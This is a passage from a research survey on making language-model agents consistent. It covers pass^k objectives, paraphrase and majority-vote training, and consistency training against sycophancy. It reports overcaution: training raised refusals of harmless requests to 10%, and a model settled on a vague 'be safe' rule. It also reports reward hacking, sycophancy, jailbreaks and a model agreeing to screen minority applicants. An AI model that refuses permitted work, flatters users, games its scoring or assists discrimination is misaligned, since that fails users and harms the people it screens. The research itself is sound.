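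Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI systems are more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. Their experiments offer limited support for such a broad prediction. Most of the tasks had a known correct answer, and they believe none involved a meaningful mismatch between what developers trained the models to do and what they intended. They accept that bias could dominate where such a mismatch exists. They also did not investigate why variance grows as runs get longer, and the commercial models they tested date from 2025.

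### Architecture

It is harder to say whether some architectures are inherently more consistent than others. The Qwen3 results don't help, because Hägele and colleagues chose that family partly for its shared architecture. They also compared models from different developers. On SWE-bench, o3-mini's error-incoherence started lowest but rose fastest as runs grew longer, while o4-mini's started higher and rose more slowly. But these models may also differ in size and training, so architecture may not be the cause.

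Models differ in how much the batch affects their arithmetic. In Qin and colleagues' tests with vLLM's standard settings, changing the batch left the raw scores identical in 60% of comparisons for Llama-3.1-8B but only 24% for Gemma3-4B. The two models differ in size as well as design. Identical scores are also a much stricter standard than identical answers. A fair test of architecture would compare different designs trained on the same data to the same accuracy and run on the same server.

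## Does rewarding correct answers also make a model consistent?

Rewarding correct answers usually makes a model more consistent on tasks it can already solve some of the time. RLVR maximises pass@1 over the training tasks (*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, 2026). That objective has no term for consistency, but raising p, the chance of success on a task, also raises pass^k, the chance that k independent attempts at the task all succeed.

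How much consistency improves depends on which tasks the model gets better at. Suppose training raises the accuracy of agents A and B from 60% to 80%. Agent B's chance of solving each task rises from 60% to 80%. Agent A still solves its six tasks every time, and it now solves the other four half the time.

| | Accuracy | pass^5 | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A before | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1 |
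| Agent A after | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Agent B before | 0.60 | 0.078 | 0.04 |
| Agent B after | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.36 |

B becomes much more dependable. A gains just as much accuracy, but its pass^5 barely changes and its outcome consistency falls, because it now succeeds at four tasks only some of the time instead of failing them every time. An operator who had been sending those four tasks to staff couldn't safely stop sending them.

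Accuracy can rise while pass^k falls. For example, a model might start out always solving one task and never solving another, then end up solving each 60% of the time. Its accuracy would rise from 50% to 60%, but its pass^5 would fall from 0.50 to 0.078.

*The Invisible Leash* (2025) works out the gains to expect from an idealised form of RLVR in which a penalty keeps the model close to its original version. The best solution multiplies the probability of every correct response to a question by the same factor, so the odds of success, p/(1 − p), grow by the same ratio on every question. If that ratio is 10, a model that solved a task 60% of the time will solve it 94% of the time, and its pass^5 will rise from 0.078 to 0.72. A task it solved 1% of the time reaches only 9%, far too low for repeated success, and a task it could never solve stays at zero. Real models share their weights across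 questions, so they won't follow this pattern exactly.

Correctness rewards also don't favour one route to the answer over another. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that the RLVR update depends only on whether a response is correct, not on how the model divides its probability among the correct responses. An airline agent earns the same reward whether it checks the fare rules or the customer's membership first. RLVR may therefore make the agent's decisions more consistent without making its actions more consistent.

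### Repeated success after training

The most direct evidence comes from counting how often a model succeeds on the same task before and after training. *Learning to Use Tools* (2026) sampled 16 responses to each math prompt at several stages of reinforcement learning. Training mainly increased the share of prompts on which all or nearly all of the 16 responses were correct, the kind of gain that raises pass^k.

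In *SENTINEL*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of a small Qwen3 model for the retail tasks of τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench. They trained one on general customer-service tasks and the other on new tasks that targeted the agent's recurring mistakes, such as picking the wrong item from several with similar names. A language model identified these mistakes from the agent's failed attempts. The last column of the table, the average of p(1 − p) over tasks, equals pass^1 minus pass^2.

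| | pass^1 | pass^2 | pass^3 | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 66.4% | 51.6% | 43.2% | 0.41 |
| Trained on general tasks | 69.0% | 55.6% | 47.4% | 0.46 |
| Trained on targeted tasks | 74.9% | 60.5% | 51.2% | 0.42 |

In both versions, the chance that a second attempt would succeed after a first success rose from 78% to 81%. But the targeted version gained over three times as much accuracy as the general one, while its outcome consistency hardly changed. It may have begun to succeed occasionally at many tasks it had always failed, as agent A did. The differences in consistency are small, though, and this is not a pure test of rewarding correct outcomes, because Wang and colleagues also gave some credit for correct intermediate tool calls.

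Changing how training assigns credit can also help a model succeed repeatedly. *Beyond High-Entropy Exploration* (2025) adjusts the credit for stretches of text that the model wrote with little uncertainty, based on whether they led to correct answers. The method raised worst@32, the lowest score among 32 responses, by 6.1 points on one Qwen2.5-Math model and 7.8 on a larger one. If every response scores 0 or 1, worst@32 is the same as pass^32.

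Leading models still often fail tasks they can solve. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran agents 20 times on each of 507 business tasks. Kimi-K3 solved 94% of the tasks at least once, but its pass^20 was 18%. Claude Opus 5 had the highest pass^20, at 48%. GPT-6 Astra came fifth on single attempts, with 58%, but second on pass^20, with 47%, so most of its successes must come from tasks it solves nearly every time. These pass^20 figures use the simple estimate, which runs too high because a task with 19 successes contributes 0.36 even though the agent failed it once.

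Milletarì and Kundu describe the gap between pass@1 and pass@k as showing which solutions a model can produce but doesn't produce consistently, so the gap is a natural reason to try reinforcement learning. But they caution that pass@k neither predicts nor limits what the model will achieve after training.

### The weight each objective gives a task

Different algorithms turn the same correct-or-wrong rewards into different objectives. Davis and Recht (2025) show in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* that several popular algorithms each maximise an increasing function of p, the probability that the model answers a given question correctly. REINFORCE, the basic method, maximises p itself. Rejection sampling, which trains the model only on its own correct answers, approximately maximises log p. GRPO approximately maximises the arcsine of the square root of p.

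The slope of the function is the weight the objective gives a task, since it measures how much the objective rises when p rises slightly. The slope of p^k is k p^(k−1), and that of pass@k is k(1 − p)^(k−1). For k = 4:

| Objective | Slope | p = 0.2 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pass^4 | 4p³ | 0.032 | 0.5 | 2.92 |
| Accuracy | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO, 2 arcsin √p | 1/√(p(1 − p)) | 2.5 | 2 | 3.33 |
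| Rejection sampling, log p | 1/p | 5 | 2 | 1.11 |
| pass@4 | 4(1 − p)³ | 2.05 | 0.5 | 0.004 |

Only comparisons within a row matter, because a developer can scale a whole row up or down with the learning rate. Training on pass^4 would give a task the model solves 90% of the time about 91 times the weight of one it solves 20% of the time, so training would focus on nearly solved tasks and neglect hard ones. Training on pass@4 would instead give the 20% task 512 times the weight of the 90% task. GRPO falls between them, giving the 90% task only 1.3 times the weight of the 20% task.

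GRPO gives nearly solved tasks a high weight, but the model learns less from them than the weight suggests because they produce few failures. Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025), in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*, express the update as the difference between what the model learns from correct and from wrong responses, multiplied by √(p(1 − p)), where p is the model's success rate on the task. The multiplier is 0.4 at p = 0.2, 0.3 at p = 0.9 and 0.1 at p = 0.99. A model that succeeds 99% of the time will get all eight of eight rollouts right in 92% of cases, and it learns nothing from the task when that happens. Yet it still has an 18% chance of failing at least once in 20 attempts. The training signal therefore fades before the model is reliable enough for an agent that repeats the same job every day.

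Davis and Recht note that all these objectives have the same ideal solution, which is to succeed on every task every time. The choice between them can affect how a model improves, and which tasks it improves on if it falls short of that ideal. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer the alternatives to plain accuracy, but an operator who needs k successes in a row has a reason to prefer p^k, because it is the probability of getting them.

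### Training on pass@k

Researchers have put much more effort into pass@k. According to *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026), the main aim of this work is to keep a model's responses diverse, so that it continues to explore and finds correct solutions. Such training can make a single attempt less reliable.

In *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*, Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) measured this trade-off. They trained a small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, on pass@8 and tested it on 500 held-out problems, with 32 responses to each. Averaged over five training runs, pass@8 rose from 83.8% to 85.5%, while pass@1 fell from 70.1% to 67.7%.

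On any single problem, pass@1 and pass@8 can't conflict, because raising the model's chance of answering correctly raises both. They can conflict across problems because all the problems share one set of weights, so an update that helps with one problem can hurt another. Barakat and colleagues call this prompt interference. Training on pass@8 puts most of the emphasis on problems the model rarely solves. If the updates for those problems make the model worse at the ones it usually solves, pass@1, its average accuracy, falls. In the training runs, the pass@8 and pass@1 updates pointed in increasingly opposed directions.

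Consistency probably fell too. The higher pass@8 shows that the model improved on some hard problems, so average accuracy must have fallen because of larger losses on problems it had been solving at least some of the time, which are the ones that contribute to pass^k.

Developers can reduce the trade-off between pass@1 and pass@k by changing k as training proceeds. Walder and Karkhanis report in *Pass@K Policy Optimization* that this often gives strong pass@1 along with large gains in pass@k.

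Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, use a gentler objective that they call multi-moment policy optimization (MMPO). In their main setting, it minimises the expected number of attempts until the first success, counting no more than five. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on about 7,500 mathematics problems and averaged the results over five benchmarks:

| | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
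| Before training | 27.2% |
| GRPO | 45.0% |
| Pass@K training (K = 3) | 45.9% |
| MMPO | 47.6% |

MMPO also raised pass@16 to 66.2%, compared with 62.2% for GRPO. On a smaller model with 1.7 billion parameters, MMPO was only 0.8 points more accurate than GRPO. Zhang and colleagues evaluated each method every 20 steps and reported its best average, which makes all the scores somewhat optimistic.

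These results don't show that MMPO makes a model more consistent. Zhang and colleagues prove that, between models of equal accuracy, their objective favours the one whose success rates are more even across problems, and the trained model's success rates were more even than GRPO's. Pass^k instead favours the model with less even rates. Agent B scores better under MMPO's objective because it needs an average of 1.65 attempts while agent A needs 2.6, but A has by far the higher pass^5. MMPO could still raise pass^k as a side effect of raising accuracy.

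### Training on pass^k

As of December 2026, no published work appears to train a model on pass^k itself, although the mathematics for doing so exists. Thrampoulidis and colleagues apply their training recipe to pass@k, but it works for any smooth function of p, so it would also cover p^4. The developer multiplies GRPO's score for each rollout by the function's slope and by √(p(1 − p)), using the observed success rate in place of p. Davis and Recht describe another method that would target p^4 exactly with as few as four rollouts.

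A more likely obstacle is that a model starts training with few tasks it can nearly solve. Under this recipe with k = 4, a task with seven successes in eight rollouts would get a multiplier 343 times that of a task with one success, so a weak model would learn very slowly. A developer could train on accuracy first and switch to pass^k once the model's success rate was above about 80% on most tasks. The switch would also strengthen the training signal on these high-accuracy tasks, where GRPO's signal fades, though the model would still learn nothing from a task when all its rollouts succeed.

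Penalising variance between runs comes to almost the same thing. With rewards of 0 or 1, an objective that subtracts λ times the variance, p(1 − p), from the average reward is

p − λp(1 − p) = (1 − λ)p + λp²

This is a mixture of accuracy and pass^2, and when λ is 1 it is exactly pass^2. A larger penalty is risky. When λ is 2, the slope is 4p − 1, which is negative for tasks where p is below 0.25, so training would push the model to fail those tasks more reliably.

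Existing methods with similar names mostly address other problems. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier method by Chaudhary and colleagues that maximises the average reward of the worst fraction of a model's responses to each prompt. This kind of training usually relies on graded quality scores, not on a check for correctness. If a developer applied the method to the worst quarter of responses with 0-or-1 rewards, a task would have no weight until p passed 0.75. *RiskPO* (2025) replaces the average reward in RLVR with a risk-averse objective and reports better results than GRPO in mathematics and programming, but presents them as a gain in reasoning ability, not repeatability. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) penalises variance in the estimate of the reward, not in the model's success from run to run.

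### New abilities or more reliable old ones

In 2025, Yue and colleagues began a dispute over whether RLVR gives a model new abilities or concentrates its probability on answers it could already give (often called sharpening). They found that trained models had higher pass@k than their base models (the versions before RLVR) when k was small, but lower when k was large. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) interprets this as polarisation, in which training pushes the chance of a correct answer towards 1 on some problems and lowers it on others.

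This kind of sharpening improves consistency. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 30% of the time, and training raises its success rate to 95% on the first but lowers it to 2% on the second. Pass@32 falls from almost 1 to 0.74, because the model may now miss the second problem in all 32 attempts. But accuracy rises from 30% to 48.5%, pass^5 from 0.002 to 0.39, and outcome consistency from 0.16 to 0.87. The trained model is therefore more useful to an airline that gets one attempt per customer, but less useful to a mathematician who can check many attempts.

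Later experiments suggest that sharpening is not the only effect of rewarding correct answers. *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with three methods and found that pass@K on five mathematics benchmarks was higher after training at every K up to 32. The base model solved 19% of problems in one attempt and 63% in 32. It might still overtake the trained models at a larger K, and the comparison used one training run per method.

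The case that reinforcement learning teaches new abilities is stronger for agents. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai and Shao (2026) found that its advantage in tool use grew as they allowed more attempts. If training had only sharpened existing abilities, the advantage would have shrunk. Supervised fine-tuning on the same data reduced what the agent could solve, so they attribute the gain to the agent's own exploration rather than the extra data.

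Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, also found that trained agents stayed ahead of base models on four benchmarks as the number of attempts grew. To compare individual steps, they put the base and trained models in the same situations and sampled 16 actions from each. The trained model chose better actions than the base model in only 47% of situations in a programming task and 43% in FrozenLake, a game of crossing a grid without falling into holes. After the researchers inserted a mistake, those figures rose to 67% and 66%. The trained model also recovered from the mistake to finish more of the programming tasks (38.5% against 22.9%) and more of the games (51.3% against 38.6%).

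Over a long task, greater reliability can look like a new ability. If a task takes 20 steps and an agent gets each one right 70% of the time, it will complete the task about once in 1,250 attempts, so the task would probably look impossible in a test with a few dozen attempts. At 95% per step, the agent would succeed in 36% of attempts. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, the gain came from recovering after mistakes rather than from better steps in general, but recovery also makes a long chain of steps much more likely to succeed.

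An agent that relies on recovering from its mistakes needs enough turns to do so. When Zhu and colleagues allowed fewer turns, the trained agents' advantage shrank, and on some tasks the base model did better. A pass^k score from a test with a high turn limit may therefore overstate how dependable the agent will be under a low one. The ability to recover also doesn't help when the agent can't undo an action, such as paying a refund to the wrong customer. During training on the programming task, the average reward for finishing rose by 0.331 while the average quality of individual steps fell by 0.097. Varying the number of turns allowed during training improved results across different limits and reduced this decline in step quality.

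## Can a model be trained to agree with itself across samples and rephrasings?

Yes, several methods make a model's answers agree more closely, often without an answer key. But a model can agree with itself by always giving the same wrong answer, or one too vague to contradict, so higher agreement is an improvement only if accuracy doesn't fall.

### An ordinary objective plus a consistency term

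Pres and colleagues describe consistency objectives in a general form. In one common version, training maximises

L(θ) + λ E[φ(x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂)]

L(θ) is an ordinary objective, such as the average reward for correct answers, for a model with weights θ. The inputs x₁ and x₂ are related, for example as two wordings of one request, and y₁ and y₂ are the answers the model samples for them. The function φ scores how consistent the two answers are, E averages that score over samples, and λ sets how much that average counts.

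Suppose φ is 0 when the airline agent makes the same decision on two wordings of a refund request and −1 otherwise. If the agent approves 60% of the time under either wording, its decisions differ 48% of the time, so φ averages −0.48. The term reaches its maximum of 0 whether the agent always approves or always denies, so only L(θ) favours the correct decision.

If L(θ) is the success rate p, the total is p − 2λp(1 − p). The second term is the variance penalty from the previous section, so a large λ could also make the agent fail more reliably on requests it rarely gets right.

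Training can also treat consistency as a strict requirement, or move the model towards the nearest set of answer probabilities that is consistent. Consistency doesn't have to mean identical answers. For example, φ can penalise a model for accepting both a new fact and a statement that contradicts it.

Pres and colleagues argue that some failures persist even in the largest models because answers are judged one at a time. One is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. A sycophantic answer may look reasonable alone, and the fault shows only when someone compares answers given to users with different opinions. Pres and colleagues doubt that more data will solve this, because developers have nearly exhausted the text they can easily collect.

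They also consider the objection that researchers merely replace the problem of specifying good answers with that of specifying φ. They reply that checking whether two answers agree is much easier than writing a good one, so a language model can do it. They accept that a model might learn to give cautious answers that never contradict each other. They suggest limiting how far the model drifts from its original version as an alternative to keeping an ordinary objective. They leave open how much consistency training might reduce capability.

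The last objection Pres and colleagues consider is that researchers have often built structure into a model's architecture by hand, only for larger general-purpose models to make it obsolete. They answer that they constrain the model's behaviour, not its architecture. This is only partly reassuring, because somebody still has to design φ. Their paper is an argument, so the evidence has to come from experiments with particular methods.

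### Training on paraphrases

A developer who knows the right answer can fine-tune the model on many wordings of a question, each paired with that answer. This objective scores each output separately, but it makes the answers more consistent because they all share the same target.

*Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* (2025), from Capital One and the University of Maryland, compares two methods that build on this idea. Chain of Guidance fine-tunes a model on answers that are consistent across paraphrases. Another model selects these answers by ranking candidates. Consistency alignment training first fine-tunes the model on paraphrases, then trains it to prefer responses that it judges correct by comparing them with a reference answer.

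The researchers' own method, Con-RAG, directly rewards the model for giving similar answers. It trains the model in a retrieval system, where software finds documents related to a question and the model answers from them. Rewording a question can change which documents the software finds. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, Llama-3.1-8B's answers to different wordings agreed 78% of the time when the software retrieved documents separately for each wording, and 88% when all wordings used the same documents. Roughly half of the disagreement therefore came from retrieval and the rest from the model.

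Con-RAG samples four answers to each of six paraphrases of a question, 24 in all. An answer's reward is its average similarity to the answers to the other five paraphrases. To save computation, the researchers compare each answer with only three of those 20, one from each of three randomly chosen paraphrases. They measure similarity by shared words or pairs of words. GRPO then reinforces the answers whose reward is above the average for their paraphrase.

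This reward favours the answer the model already gives most often. If similarity were 1 for matching refund decisions and 0 otherwise, and the agent approved 60% of the time under every wording, the average reward would be 0.6 for an approval and 0.4 for a denial. Training would favour approval even if the policy required a denial.

For questions with short known answers, the researchers guard against this by adding an equally weighted reward for matching the correct answer. On TriviaQA, exact matches with the answer key rose from 56% to 77%, and agreement between wordings rose from 78% to 91%. On MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts, agreement rose from 48% to 72%, but exact matches rose only from 8% to 23%. Even when any response containing the correct answer is counted, accuracy on MuSiQue reached only 25%, so most of the agreement there must be between wrong answers.

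For long answers, the researchers used no answer key, and their only safeguard was a small penalty for moving away from the original model. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B on two sets of open-ended questions. Another language model judged both accuracy and agreement.

| | ELI5 accuracy | ELI5 agreement | Natural Questions accuracy | Natural Questions agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 74% | 63% | 61% | 53% |
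| Chain of Guidance | 55% | 46% | 48% | 47% |
| Consistency alignment training | 58% | 49% | 53% | 52% |
| Con-RAG | 78% | 73% | 59% | 59% |

Con-RAG raised agreement on both sets without a clear change in accuracy. Most accuracy scores in the study are whole percentages, which suggests about 100 test questions per set. With so few questions, a four-point difference could easily be due to chance.

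Training with Chain of Guidance or consistency alignment made the model less accurate and less consistent. This is weak evidence against the two methods, because they were designed for models without retrieval and the Con-RAG researchers had to adapt them. Plain fine-tuning on the reference answers did even worse on ELI5, with 51% accuracy, so the reference answers may be poor targets for open-ended questions.

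These agreement scores also provide little evidence about repeated runs, because the researchers turned off random sampling for the main tests and measured only the effect of rewording.

### Paraphrases with and without a consistency term

A smaller experiment in the same study suggests that adding a consistency reward to a reward for correct answers can improve both accuracy and agreement. With Qwen-2.5-3B on TriviaQA, rewarding accuracy alone gave 54% exact matches and 75% agreement. Rewarding consistency alone gave 51.5% and 79%, and rewarding both gave 60% and 82%.

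Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, found no clear benefit for robots. They worked with OpenVLA, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. It had learned ten simulated tasks, each from one fixed instruction. It succeeded in 86% of attempts with those instructions but only 48% when the researchers reworded them.

The researchers trained the model further on the same demonstrations, replacing the ten instructions with 210 paraphrases. A control version had the same amount of training with the original wording. In another version, they showed the model each image once with the original instruction and once with a paraphrase, and penalised differences between the two sets of action probabilities.

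| | Original wording | Paraphrases | Phrasings withheld from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 85.6% | 47.6% | 57.6% |
| Original wording only | 82.8% | 50.8% | 56.4% |
| Paraphrases only | 81.6% | 83.6% | 83.6% |
| Both wordings plus consistency term | 84.4% | 81.6% | 81.2% |

Training on paraphrases removed almost all of the loss, including on phrasings the model had never seen. The version with the consistency term scored 2 points lower on paraphrases than the version trained on paraphrases alone, with a 95% interval from 7.2 points lower to 3.2 points higher. The two aren't perfectly matched, because the version with the consistency term spent half its training on the original wording. A closer control, which used paraphrases half the time and had no consistency term, scored 78.4% on paraphrases. With 250 attempts per test, the sample is too small to rule out a modest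 effect in either direction.

A robot could also become insensitive to wording by ignoring its instructions. Li and colleagues checked for this by giving the model the instruction for a different task and counting how often it still completed the original task. The rate was 2.4% before further training, 2.8% after training on paraphrases and 4.8% with the consistency term, so the model still relied on its instructions.

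The consistency term may have been redundant because the demonstrations already supplied the correct movements for every wording. If a model learns the right response to both wordings, its responses will mostly match anyway. Con-RAG's model got many questions wrong, so comparing its answers with each other could provide a training signal even where none was correct. A developer with reliable answers should therefore first try training on paraphrases without a consistency term.

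### Majority answers as labels

Without an answer key, a developer can treat the answer a model gives most often as correct. In an early version of this method, Prasad and colleagues (2024) trained a model to prefer answers that many of its samples shared over answers that few did.

In *TTRL* (2025), short for test-time reinforcement learning, Zuo and colleagues use the vote as a reward. The model answers a question several times, and each attempt earns 1 if its answer matches the most common one and 0 otherwise. GRPO then updates the weights just as it would if the reward came from an answer key. Zuo and colleagues train the model on a benchmark's questions, without the answers, and then test it on the same benchmark.

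In *Self-Questioning Language Models*, Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) had the model write the training questions too. The model was rewarded for writing a question only if some but not all of the sampled answers agreed. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's accuracy rose from 79% to 95% on new three-digit multiplications and from 44% to 60% on linear equations. Rewarding only the format of the answers raised accuracy to 83% and 55%, respectively. Majority voting therefore seems to explain most of the gain in multiplication but less than a third of the gain in equations.

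The effects on consistency and discrimination can be large. Suppose the airline agent handles ten requests, each with a yes-or-no decision. It gets seven of them right 70% of the time and the other three right 40% of the time. If training pushes every request all the way to its majority decision, the results are

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 61% | 70% |
| pass^5 | 0.12 | 0.70 |
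| pass@5 | 0.97 | 0.70 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.12 | 1 |
| Agreement on the seven requests | 70% | 100% |
| Agreement on the other three | 60% | 100% |

Agreement here is the share of decisions on a request that match the majority decision. Training makes the agent more accurate and far more consistent, but it now gets three requests wrong every time. Before training, an operator who sampled many decisions could have spotted those three by their lower agreement. After training, agreement is 100% on every request, so the operator can't use it to tell right decisions from wrong ones.

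The vote is also unreliable when the model takes few samples. If the model decides correctly 60% of the time, the majority of eight decisions will be wrong 29% of the time, counting half of the ties as wrong, and the majority of 64 will be wrong about 5% of the time. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies this sampling problem, which varies from one prompt to another. More samples don't help when the model's most likely answer is wrong. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that on complex questions the majority may reflect a systematic mistake, and that voting discards correct answers in the minority.

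### When the majority is wrong

Rewarding a model for giving the answer that wins a majority vote among its samples can reinforce a wrong answer. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a cycle in which the reward makes the winning answer more common, so it wins the next vote by a larger margin.

*JURY-RL* (2026) explains that GRPO makes a growing majority harder to overturn. The algorithm subtracts the average reward from each rollout's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the rewards. If rollouts are rewarded for matching the majority and seven of eight agree, each of the seven scores about +0.38 and the dissenter scores about −2.65. When the dissenter is right, training most strongly discourages the only correct answer.

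The reward's overall accuracy can look high even when every rewarded answer is wrong. Suppose 8 of 32 rollouts share one wrong answer and the other 24 give different wrong answers. The vote correctly withholds the reward from the 24, so it is correct for 75% of the rollouts, but it rewards 8 wrong answers and no right ones. *TRUER* (2026) checked the rewards while training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on mathematics problems. In the last part of training, 82% of the reward errors were rewards for wrong answers, and the rest were correct answers that went unrewarded.

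In the most extreme failure, the model gives the same answer to every question. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on science questions with majority-vote rewards. By step 846, the model was answering 0 to unrelated problems and earning the full reward because all its rollouts agreed. In one case, it correctly calculated in its reasoning that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, but still gave 0 as its final answer.

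*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) attributes this collapse, in which errors on separate questions merge, to the weights that all the questions share. An update that favours an answer on one question can also favour it on others, where it may then start winning votes. In these experiments, collapse became more common as the training set grew. This fits an earlier finding the paper cites, that training was stable on up to 128 problems but regularly went wrong on 512 or more.

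Training a model toward its own majority answers doesn't always harm it, even when those answers are wrong. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) trained a model on 32 problems, nearly all chosen because the model's majority answer was wrong. After 100 steps, its majority answers were wrong on all 32, but the model didn't collapse and its results on other benchmarks improved.

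*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) offers an explanation. In its tests, majority-vote errors were mostly specific to each question, so they tended to cancel out and leave the general lesson intact. Shared errors, such as answering 0 to everything, don't cancel. The paper compares the update from a faulty reward with the update from correct labels, giving a score of 1 when they point in the same direction and a negative score when they point in opposing directions. Randomly reversing 20% of the rewards left the score at about 1. Reversing 20% by a rule shared across all questions lowered it to 0.29, and reversing 31% that way lowered it to −0.13.

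A developer who wants better general reasoning may therefore tolerate some cases where the model's majority answer is wrong. An airline whose agent handles the same kind of request every day has less reason to tolerate them, because training may make the agent repeat the wrong decision consistently on those requests.

The most dependable safeguards against rewarding a popular wrong answer use outside information. *JURY-RL* lets the model vote on an answer but checks the winner with a formal proof before rewarding it. *Tool Verification* checks answers with an external tool, which can overturn a popular wrong one. Both methods need questions whose answers software can check, so they would do little to help with a question such as whether to grant a disputed refund.

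*Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a system that uses only the votes. For each question, it tracks how dominant the leading answer is and how often the leader has changed, and it intervenes when the pattern looks dangerous. This could catch a correct answer as it loses its lead, but a wrong answer that has led comfortably from the start would produce the same statistics as a right one.

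### Ignoring irrelevant cues

Some methods train a model to give the same answer when a user adds something irrelevant, such as an opinion about what the answer should be. Chua and colleagues introduced bias-augmented consistency training in 2024. The model first answers a plain version of the prompt, and fine-tuning then teaches it to give that same answer, y, to versions with misleading additions. As *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) sets it out, training minimises

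−Σ log p(y | x)

where the sum runs over the altered prompts x. The original model supplies y, so nobody has to write target answers.

Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared this method with activation consistency training in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025). Activation consistency training trains a model so that its activations for an altered prompt match those for the plain one. Activations are the numbers a model computes internally as it reads. The two methods reduced sycophancy by similar amounts. Training on outputs protected better against jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety rules, while training on activations left refusals of harmless requests almost unchanged. Irpan and colleagues had expected activation training to work better and say they were wrong.

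*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) measures sycophancy as the difference between how often a model gives an answer when the user suggests it and how often it gives that answer unprompted. If the airline agent approves a refund 60% of the time normally and 85% when the customer insists the policy allows it, the difference is 25 points. The paper compares four consistency methods on five models and also tests general knowledge, in case the training damages capability.

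Training a model on its own answer to the plain request reinforces that answer whether or not it is right. If the agent misreads the policy and denies the plain request, training teaches it to deny every version of the request. The 25-point difference would disappear, but the customer would still not get the refund.

*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) describes a related problem. Africa and Mani applied consistency training to models that researchers had deliberately given particular faults. The training reduced some of these faults, including reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored, but it made sycophancy worse.

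Whether consistency training reduces or reinforces sycophancy depends on what varies between the prompts, which explains the apparent conflict with Irpan and colleagues. If one prompt contains the user's opinion and the other doesn't, a sycophantic model gives different answers and the training corrects it. If the model flatters the user in every version, flattery is the consistent behaviour and the training reinforces it. Africa and Mani recommend dealing with such faults before consistency training and testing the model again afterwards. They caution that deliberately induced faults may not behave like natural ones, and that many of their measurements rely on language models as judges.

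### Matching behaviour to stated rules

Consistency training can also compare a model's description of its behaviour with the behaviour itself. In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026), several of whom had earlier co-written the position paper, sampled a description and a response separately, scored how well the description predicted the response, and trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to raise the score. The training could change the description to fit the behaviour, the behaviour to fit the description, or both.

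Their first test used 100 imaginary coins, each with a name and its own chance of heads. Fine-tuning taught the model to write out a series of flips for every coin, but the training data stated the chance of heads for only 50 of them. For 40 of the others, the researchers then rewarded the model for stating a chance that fitted its own flips. If 70 of 100 flips are heads, a stated chance of 0.7 scores −0.61 per flip, 0.5 scores −0.69 and 0.9 scores −0.76, so the accurate answer scores highest. An additional term discouraged the model from changing its flips to match the chance it stated.

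They measured the fit with R², which is 1 for perfect descriptions and 0 for descriptions no better than giving every coin the average chance. On ten coins kept out of this training, R² rose from 0.24 to 0.64, so the model had learned to describe behaviour it had not been given descriptions of. A comparison model that had learned the true chances for the other 90 coins scored 0.62.

Their second test concerned refusals. The model stated a rule for a category of requests, such as those involving personal information, and separately responded to a request in that category. Early versions tended to settle on "be safe" as the rule for every category. That rule is hard to break, but it doesn't tell a user which requests the model will refuse.

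As safeguards, the researchers asked for specific criteria and averaged the verdicts of eight judges with conflicting ethical outlooks, so that they would disagree over a vague rule. When training changed the model's behaviour, the researchers also penalised unnecessary refusals and continued ordinary instruction training. Without these measures, a model that said it refused everything, and did, would score perfectly.

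To test the rules, Gemini wrote two requests for each one, one the model should refuse and one it should accept. After training on descriptions alone, the model refused 92% of the requests it should refuse, up from 36%, and accepted 99% of those it should accept.

Training the behaviour instead reduced the success rate of harmful requests on HarmBench, a safety test, from 15% to 0.5%. It also raised refusals of harmless requests from 1% to 10%. The researchers call this a small shift, but many users would notice it. Accuracy on a general-knowledge test stayed within about two points of the original 62%, though the test's 200 questions are too few to reliably detect a small loss.

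Some of the agreement between rules and responses came from weaker rules. One user asked the model to read university applications and flag minority applicants who might struggle with the institution's "traditional values". The original model agreed to help, although its rule prohibited promoting discrimination. After training on descriptions, the model still agreed to help, but its rule now prohibited only things like explosives recipes and instructions for suicide. All eight judges called the rule and the response consistent, even though their instructions were to reject a rule that didn't address the request.

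The method also needs examples on both sides of a rule, such as requests the model refuses as well as requests it complies with. Qwen3-8B complied with so many requests that it had little chance to learn from the training when it would refuse.

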